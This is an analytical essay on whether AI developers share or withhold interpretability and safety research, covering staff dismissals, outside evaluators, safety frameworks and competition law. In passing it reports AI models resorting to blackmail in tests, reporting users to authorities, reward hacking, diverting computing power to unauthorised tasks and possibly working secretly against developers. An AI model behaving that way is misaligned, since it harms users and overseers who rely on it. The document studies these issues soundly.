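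Other former employees have complained mainly about limits on publishing work about policy and the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on these risks, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for AGI, gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites an unnamed former policy researcher who said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Another unnamed former employee said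 that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, had mostly been free to publish until OpenAI disbanded it.

Interpretability research may have been easier to publish than policy research. Gao, who works on interpretability, reports the fewest obstacles, and a paper on sparse autoencoders is less likely to worry a company's communications department than one arguing that the company is unprepared for its own technology.

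The evidence about Anthropic is weaker because it comes from two unnamed employees whose remarks appear in the same essay. In late 2023, one told the essay's author that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt the company commercially, though it did not publish everything. In 2025, another said that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed the usefulness of each paper against the effort of writing it. Both had an interest in their employer's reputation. Their description fits what Anthropic has released, including its circuit-tracing tools and the code for its natural language autoencoders, but outsiders cannot see what it has withheld.

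### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

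A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In it, they say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders ever went beyond their jobs. They also deny leaking to the press a story about a kind of model that is harder to monitor.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he told his managers what he was doing and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which she had permission to read for recruiting. The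 letter says she asked the IT department to end this access but it failed to do so, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

OpenAI denies that it punished the three safety researchers it fired for caring about safety. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

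Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, and Korbak's evidence is his memory of a conversation. The claim that the researchers shared secrets with METR goes further than OpenAI's public statements. It fits Korbak's case at most, because Wang's explanation does not involve METR.

An earlier dispute at OpenAI was similar, and this account also comes from one side. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the company fired in 2024, says he had shared a document on safety and security with outside researchers after removing sensitive details, which he calls "totally normal" there at the time. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI considered the document sensitive because of a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner also says the company told him that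 a memo he had sent to the board about security was a major reason for his dismissal.

None of these cases was about publishing interpretability research, but they matter here because researchers also pass on methods in conversation and by reading each other's drafts. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former employee as saying that breakthroughs at OpenAI tend to "diffuse around informally". If employees do not know what they may discuss, less will spread this way, even if the company's publication policy stays the same. The three researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that it would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR. OpenAI has not ended that work so far, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its safety from inside the company.

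### Why a developer might hoard safety research

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses "safety hoarding" to mean withholding important safety research for commercial gain, much as self-driving car companies withhold crash records. Its author is confident that the leading developers keep some safety research to themselves but much less sure of their reasons.

The essay lists several possible motives for withholding safety research. A developer may want to be the only one that business customers trust, or the first to comply when the law becomes stricter. It may have a safety method that also improves its product, for example by reducing reward hacking. It may have found a method that works but costs too much to use, and if it published the method, people would ask why it doesn't use it. A paper on an unsolved problem may also make the developer look bad.

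Anthropic's experience suggests that the last worry is realistic. One reader of the essay commented that many news articles attacked Claude after Anthropic published tests in which the model resorted to blackmail or reported users to the authorities. Another reader thought Anthropic had invited the criticism by seeming to present reporting users as a desirable feature, although Anthropic's own document had described such behaviour as reaching "concerning extremes". A rival that had seen the same behaviour in its own model could have avoided this coverage by not publishing the results.

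A third reader raised a more basic objection. A customer who chooses a safer developer barely changes the world's risk of an AI catastrophe, and would benefit just as much if the developer gave its methods to everyone. Customers who care about that risk therefore have no reason to reward a developer for keeping research to itself. On this view, withholding research attracts customers only if the research prevents ordinary failures, such as wrong answers or leaked data. The essay's author replied that the two kinds of research overlap. A model that diverts computing power to an unauthorised task runs up its customer's bill, and may also be showing an early sign of something much worse. Much of the recent interpretability research also serves both purposes. For example, a probe that detects reward hacking may help both to sell a model and to reveal a dangerous one.

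The innocent explanations for not publishing are at least as plausible. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team could spend on the next model. Much useful safety work is engineering that adds little to what others have published, so researchers don't think it worth writing up. Some results would help attackers, such as a way to get past the safeguards of a model already in use. Others could cause a false alarm if published before anyone had checked them. Some researchers also worry that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI will learn to misbehave. According to the essay, most unpublished work probably stays that way because researchers lack the time to write it up or because it adds little that is new.

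Dangerous content is a weaker explanation for withholding interpretability research than for withholding research on some other subjects. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish. They expect more secrecy about robustness, because a paper on defences may show attackers how to defeat them.

### How to tell the explanations apart

From outside, a hoarded result looks the same as one that nobody had time to write up. Someone with access to a developer's records could look for differences such as these:

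| What the records show | Commercial motive | Lack of time or novelty | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers block a finished paper | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| The developer shares the result privately with a rival's safety team | Unlikely | Likely, if the rival asks | Likely, with precautions |
| Harmless but embarrassing results come out less often | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
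| The paper appears once rivals have the method anyway | Likely | Only by chance | Likely |

Suppose an auditor found that a developer had finished 100 studies of similar quality, none dangerous to publish, and that half made its models look good and half made them look bad. If the developer had published 30 of the favourable studies and 10 of the unfavourable ones, lack of time would be a poor explanation for the difference, because a split that uneven would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such cases.

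*On closed-door AI safety research* proposes such audits, in which outsiders would see unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement. It also proposes quicker ways to publish early results. These quicker routes would be useful in themselves, and would also help outsiders judge why developers still leave some results unpublished. A developer that can post a rough note in an afternoon, as Anthropic's interpretability team has done, cannot so easily blame lack of time for withholding an important result.

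Without such records, the main evidence that developers hoard interpretability methods is the reports about Google DeepMind, which are not specifically about interpretability. Google DeepMind's release of Gemma Scope and Anthropic's release of its tracing tools are evidence against routine hoarding, though developers could still be keeping back their most valuable methods.

Competitors can't be sure from Anthropic's papers what it has studied, which makes it harder to follow the advice to work on whatever Anthropic has neglected. If a subject is missing from the papers, it may be that nobody there has studied it, or that a team has studied it for a year without publishing.

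### Whether to publish interpretability research at all

Some safety researchers think that certain interpretability findings should stay private for the public's sake, because understanding how models work could also help people build more powerful ones. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued for deciding case by case, based on how much a finding helps make AI safe compared with how much it helps make AI more capable. They recommended publishing most work that is unlikely to improve capabilities, and showing riskier work first to a few trusted people and organisations. A probe for harmful requests would probably count as low-risk, while an explanation of why one model design learns faster than another would probably count as riskier.

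Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, made a stronger case for secrecy. He supported interpretability research and guessed that the field was not yet close to findings that would greatly improve AI. He accepted that secrecy would hinder the field's growth. But he expected that if the field succeeded, it would find serious capability improvements before it made AI safe, and would have to stop publishing before then. He favoured a network of researchers from different organisations who would share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He thought it much more important, though, to keep research that directly improves capabilities private.

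One argument against secrecy is that interpretability depends more on good tools than on a few great insights, and tools improve when many people use them. Early cars became reliable through thousands of small changes, and popular machine-learning software improved because users complained, fixed bugs and rewrote parts of it. On this view, publishing would be worthwhile even if it put AI capabilities six months further ahead in five years, provided everyone could then look inside their models easily.

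Whether publishing the tools is worthwhile depends on how much they speed up safety research. Suppose a dangerous level of capability would arrive in 60 months without public tools and in 54 months with them. Safety research would have to go at least 11 percent faster to make the same progress by then. If the dangerous level were only 18 months away and public tools still brought it forward by six months, safety research would have to go 50 percent faster. The argument for openness is therefore weaker for someone who expects very capable AI soon, unless the tools would bring that date forward by less when there is less time.

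The history of circuit tracing supports the argument about tools, because a closed group might never have combined Anthropic's method with Google DeepMind's transcoders. The H3 and Hyena model designs are only weak evidence that publishing interpretability research speeds up AI.

Soares's network would also be hard to run among competing developers. Their interpretability teams now look for faulty training data and reward hacking, and fixing either can make a model safer and more capable. A researcher who promised not to advance capabilities would struggle to do that job, and nobody outside the company could check whether they kept the promise.

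A developer that accepted Amodei's invitation could follow Hobbhahn and Chan's advice fairly easily for most of its work. It could publish its probes and tracing tools and hold back findings that might make models more powerful. But those findings are also the ones it would most want to keep from Anthropic for commercial reasons. If a few independent researchers decided which findings were too risky to publish, outsiders would have more reason to believe that the developer was withholding them for safety.

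## How competitors responded to each other's safety work

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one developer's visible safety work pushes its rivals to match it. Cases in which one developer acted and a rival later did something similar are fairly easy to find. Such a case is better evidence of a response if the rival referred to the first developer's work and had no other strong reason to act then. The response matters more if the rival also committed staff, money or computing power.

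### OpenAI and Goodfire

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024. McGrath had earlier helped start DeepMind's interpretability team. In April 2025 Goodfire raised $50 million from investors led by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that also backs Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly invested $1 million. Amodei's essay appeared a week later and mentioned that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

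That summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were scrambling to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A price above $5 billion would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that the companies discussed a partnership as well as a purchase, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, the former OpenAI researcher who argues that most individual neurons are understandable.

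The $5 billion price is very high for a field with an estimated 100 to 200 full-time researchers. If each researcher costs $1 million a year, that sum would employ 150 of them for 33 years. OpenAI would also have acquired software, customers and a team that already worked well together, and it might have paid mostly in its own shares. Even so, the talks suggest its leaders thought they lacked something they could not quickly build.

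Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it believed it could be more valuable in some other way (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This could mean that Goodfire expected to do more good by working with many developers, or that its owners expected the company to be worth more later. Both could be true, and no public evidence shows which motive Goodfire had.

On 16 November 2026 the companies agreed to a smaller arrangement. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, where they will use Goodfire's platform to monitor training runs, find the causes of faults and work on alignment. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying the findings are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. It is a good way to improve OpenAI's models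 but provides only weak independent oversight.

Anthropic had invested in Goodfire more than a year before OpenAI's talks, but there is no sign that OpenAI was responding to this. The breaches explain the talks much better. Henry found no mention of interpretability in the reports he searched on the Hugging Face breach, but the talks suggest that OpenAI's leaders were looking for such tools, perhaps because reading transcripts had not answered all their questions. The case supports the view that a developer invests in interpretability when it has a fault to explain, regardless of what its rivals do.

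### What an independent supplier changes

A supplier that works for several developers can charge for some of the benefit that rivals would otherwise get without paying. Suppose a tool costs $30 million to develop and is worth $15 million to each of three developers. None of them would build it alone. A supplier that charged each developer $12 million would take in $36 million, a profit of $6 million, and each developer would gain $3 million.

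A supplier also learns from each job. If Goodfire's researchers discover at OpenAI that a kind of probe stops working during long training runs, confidentiality rules may prevent them from describing those runs to another customer, but they can still improve their software and will avoid relying on that probe in similar runs elsewhere. Goodfire employs people who have worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, so it already combines several developers' experience.

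If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it could have stopped selling the tools to others. In the example, it would then have paid $30 million for something worth $15 million to it, which would have made sense only if keeping the tools from rivals was worth at least another $15 million. OpenAI could instead have kept selling the software, but Anthropic or Google would have been unlikely to let OpenAI's employees examine their unreleased models, so Goodfire would have lost its chance to learn from them. OpenAI would also have gained control over what Goodfire published.

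A purchase would have had advantages too. OpenAI's researchers and Goodfire's could have worked together permanently, with fewer secrets between them, and a $5 billion sale would have encouraged others to start interpretability companies. But an independent Goodfire is probably more useful to the industry, as long as developers trust it with their models. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire does not seem to have deterred OpenAI.

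### Outside evaluators with desks and badges

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking developers to "pace" the frontier, meaning to slow the development of the most capable AI. He also announced in the essay that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings.

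Altman replied publicly the same day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing, called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right."

This is the clearest example of one developer's safety work prompting another's, because Altman said what he was responding to. He also had other reasons. His promise came after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field and worries about catastrophic risk had drawn public attention, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company had supported independent evaluations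 of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Anthropic's pledge therefore probably affected the timing and wording of OpenAI's pledge more than OpenAI's willingness to admit outsiders.

Anthropic gave details 33 days after the essay, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

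OpenAI took 65 days. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates them. Apart from Goodfire's, the arrangements at the two companies compare as follows:

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's safety practices in general | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
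| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Free discussion only with pre-approved employees; redaction of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One selected run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Redactions; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

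Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, with access to a handful of models and their unedited written reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce writes that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

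Other researchers were blunter. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed in October, called Altman's original promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI responded that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

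OpenAI presents the programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in late September. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for not mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He still considers the programme a real step, which nobody forced the company to take, and thinks its partners are credible and its questions valuable. Both the criticism and the praise are fair. Altman could match Anthropic's promise in a few hours because writing a post takes almost no effort, whereas giving outsiders access takes staff time and exposes secrets.

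It should soon be clear how far OpenAI goes. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused, and the two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Confidentiality should stop it from sharing Anthropic's unpublished methods with OpenAI, but its staff can judge each company's practices against the best they have seen, much as the nuclear industry's inspection teams do.

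### Written safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It described dangerous abilities future models might have, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and the safeguards Anthropic would need before developing or releasing such models. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The documents differ in detail, but all three call for testing models for dangerous abilities and strengthening the safeguards when a model reaches a threshold.

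Anthropic has cited this sequence as a success for the race to the top. The order of events is consistent with that claim, and the three-month gap is short enough to suggest that Anthropic's policy at least sped OpenAI up. But the evaluator now called METR had been promoting such policies to the whole industry, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

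Government influence explains the next wave of safety frameworks even better. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published frameworks or drafts that month. Without the deadline, the four competitors seem unlikely to have responded to Anthropic's 2023 policy within days of each other. The policy may still have mattered, because it gave governments an example of what to ask for.

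Frameworks are mainly promises to take precautions, so how much they burden developers depends on whether developers keep them when doing so is hard. Several developers reserved the right to relax their precautions if rivals were less careful. A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

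In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more powerful models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic promised to publish more about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It would still consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

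Rivals' behaviour can therefore lower precautions as well as raise them. A promise to match competitors doesn't determine the level they will all end up at. Suppose two developers each promise to use at least as large a share of their computing power for safety tests as the other does. Both keep their promises if they each use 8 percent, but also if they each use 2 percent. One of them has to raise its share first and keep it there long enough for the other to follow. Kaplan's explanation implies that Anthropic no longer thought it could do this alone if it meant halting training.

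Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment is only weak evidence that it would cut interpretability research for the same reason, because that research does not require a halt in training.

### Team sizes and budgets

Amodei asked competitors to spend more on interpretability, so the best way to judge their response would be to compare their spending before and after April 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have not published figures that allow this comparison.

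The available evidence on staffing is weak. Eight people signed Google DeepMind's December 2025 announcement of its new direction, but the team may include others who didn't sign. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire adds people, but it could also mean that OpenAI prefers to use outside experts instead of expanding its own team.

The recent changes of direction make budgets harder to compare, even from inside a company. A developer might move five people from studying circuits to building monitors and hire ten engineers to run those monitors. Its interpretability team would then have grown by ten, shrunk by five or stayed the same, depending on which jobs count as interpretability. A useful disclosure would separate research from running tools and list the computing power used for each.

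Announced resources are a poor substitute for figures on what a team actually receives. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI disbanded the team, that it had never received that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. A competitor's statement that it takes interpretability seriously would deserve similar caution.

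There is thus no public evidence that Amodei's essay led a competitor to spend more, though there is also no good evidence that it didn't. The largest sum anyone is known to have considered since the essay is $5 billion, which OpenAI considered spending on Goodfire but did not.

### Agreements between developers

Developers can also cooperate directly. Their agreements so far have mostly concerned threats, tests and internal controls, and none is a joint programme of interpretability research.

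The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025, a few weeks before Amodei's essay, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities of advanced AI. If one company discovers a new way around its safeguards, it can warn the others before attackers use it on them. Nuclear operators send each other similar alerts. A developer learns from a warning what to look for, but not necessarily how to find it. The Forum also shares some methods through its technical reports on good practice.

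In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models through the usual API, with some external safeguards relaxed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks, and that OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than the Claude model Anthropic compared it with. Anthropic published this result even though it favoured its rival. It also argued that such tests work better when organisations share their findings, because no single team can explore all the useful scenarios.

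Each company learned more from the exercise than it would have from a warning, because it saw how the other's tests worked on its own models. But neither gave the other access to its model's activations, so the exchange could cover only behaviour. Giving that access would in practice mean giving access to the model itself, which is each company's most valuable secret. Both could instead apply the same interpretability method to their own models and exchange the results, with an evaluator such as METR checking that each had done so properly.

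OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to further tests of each other's AI. According to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published in September 2026, OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategies in response to fears among employees and others, and the near-deal seems to date from before the summer's security incidents. That would make it an unusual attempt at cooperation without a recent scandal behind it.

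Amodei's proposal for pacing would involve closer contact between developers. He asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that they could discuss safety. Constantin notes that Amodei wanted governments only to permit the conversations, not to take part in them. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers might slow down if each could count on the others to do the same. The talks could also cover safety methods, but their main purpose would be to coordinate the pace of development.

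The White House Accord followed on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. They agreed to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor check them and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. President Trump called the document "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

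In December the companies agreed that by the end of 2026 each would have a team that monitors the safety of its models, an external auditor, and a timetable for technical controls. They must set minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, when they also aim to hold their first board reviews. But the commitments are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

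| Arrangement | What competitors learn from each other | Does it share safety methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | No, mainly warnings |
| OpenAI and Anthropic cross-tests, 2025 | Faults in their own models | Partly, through each other's tests |
| Further cross-tests, nearly agreed | Probably the same | Probably the same |
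| Amodei's proposed talks on pacing | Safety concerns and perhaps plans | Possibly, but not the main purpose |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Little, since auditors report to each company's own board | No |

The Accord could still increase demand for interpretability. An auditor who asks how a company knows its model is not deceiving its testers may want more evidence than the model's written reasoning. Six companies looking for that evidence at once would be a promising market for Goodfire and any developer willing to share its tools.

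### What competition law allows

US competition law treats joint research more leniently than an agreement to slow down. An agreement between competitors to limit what they produce can be illegal whatever its purpose, which is why Amodei wants an exemption. For joint research, a law passed in 1984, three years before Sematech began, requires courts to weigh a venture's actual effects on competition. Partners who notify the authorities in advance risk paying only for the damage they cause, instead of the usual three times that amount.

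Sharing warnings is also fairly safe legally. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to break competition law. But in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which left companies with less official advice about arrangements whose legality is less clear.

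An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Constantin explains that the European Commission stopped exempting individual agreements in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbour since then for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Companies must therefore judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. The European Union has a general exemption for joint research, but competitors qualify automatically only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together would probably exceed that in any market for advanced AI models. They could still cooperate lawfully if the benefits outweighed the harm to competition, but they would have to be ready to prove it.

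Regulators have reason to be suspicious when competitors meet to discuss making their products safer or cleaner. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The carmakers had used technical meetings about a useful technology to limit how well it would work. The same danger exists in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, where firms that decide together how much research to do can agree to do less.

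A joint interpretability programme could reduce the risk of breaching competition law by setting a minimum contribution and leaving members free to do more on their own, as Sematech did. A developer that publishes its methods independently avoids that risk altogether because it has made no agreement with anyone. Competition law is therefore not a good reason to keep an interpretability method secret, though it is a plausible obstacle to developers coordinating their pace.

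### Public money and disclosure rules

Governments have taken small steps towards the public funding that Arrow recommended. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the same month the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million for outside research on subjects including interpretability. Anthropic was one of its first partners, and OpenAI pledged £5.6 million in February 2026. Both companies were willing to support research that neither would own. But the sums are small for them, and a government had invited each to take part, so this is not strong evidence that one was answering the other.

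An industry fund could raise much more. If AI developers each contributed 1 percent of sales, as Sematech's members did, but without a cap, Anthropic would pay $670 million a year, based on its annualized third-quarter revenue of about $67 billion. At $1 million per researcher, that alone could employ more than three times as many full-time interpretability researchers as there are now. The field could not train people that fast, so a levy of 0.1 percent would be a more sensible start.

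Amodei's essay also proposes light regulation, in which governments would require developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He argues that companies could then learn from each other, and that everyone could see which ones were behaving more responsibly. California adopted part of this idea in a law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on the risks of new models, but it lets them leave out trade secrets and does not require them to use interpretability.

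Full openness can remove the commercial motive for research, as it did in the first model of two developers. A disclosure rule could preserve most of that motive by requiring developers to report their results but not their designs. For instance, a developer might have to report that it examined an AI model's activations before release, that this raised five suspicions, and that further tests confirmed two of them. Competitors would learn whether the method was worth having without learning how to build it.

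Reports of this kind would supply much of the missing evidence, including whether interpretability finds faults that cheaper tests miss. But if only the developers that look inside their models have to report what they find, a company could avoid embarrassment by not looking. The rule should therefore also require developers that don't look to say so.
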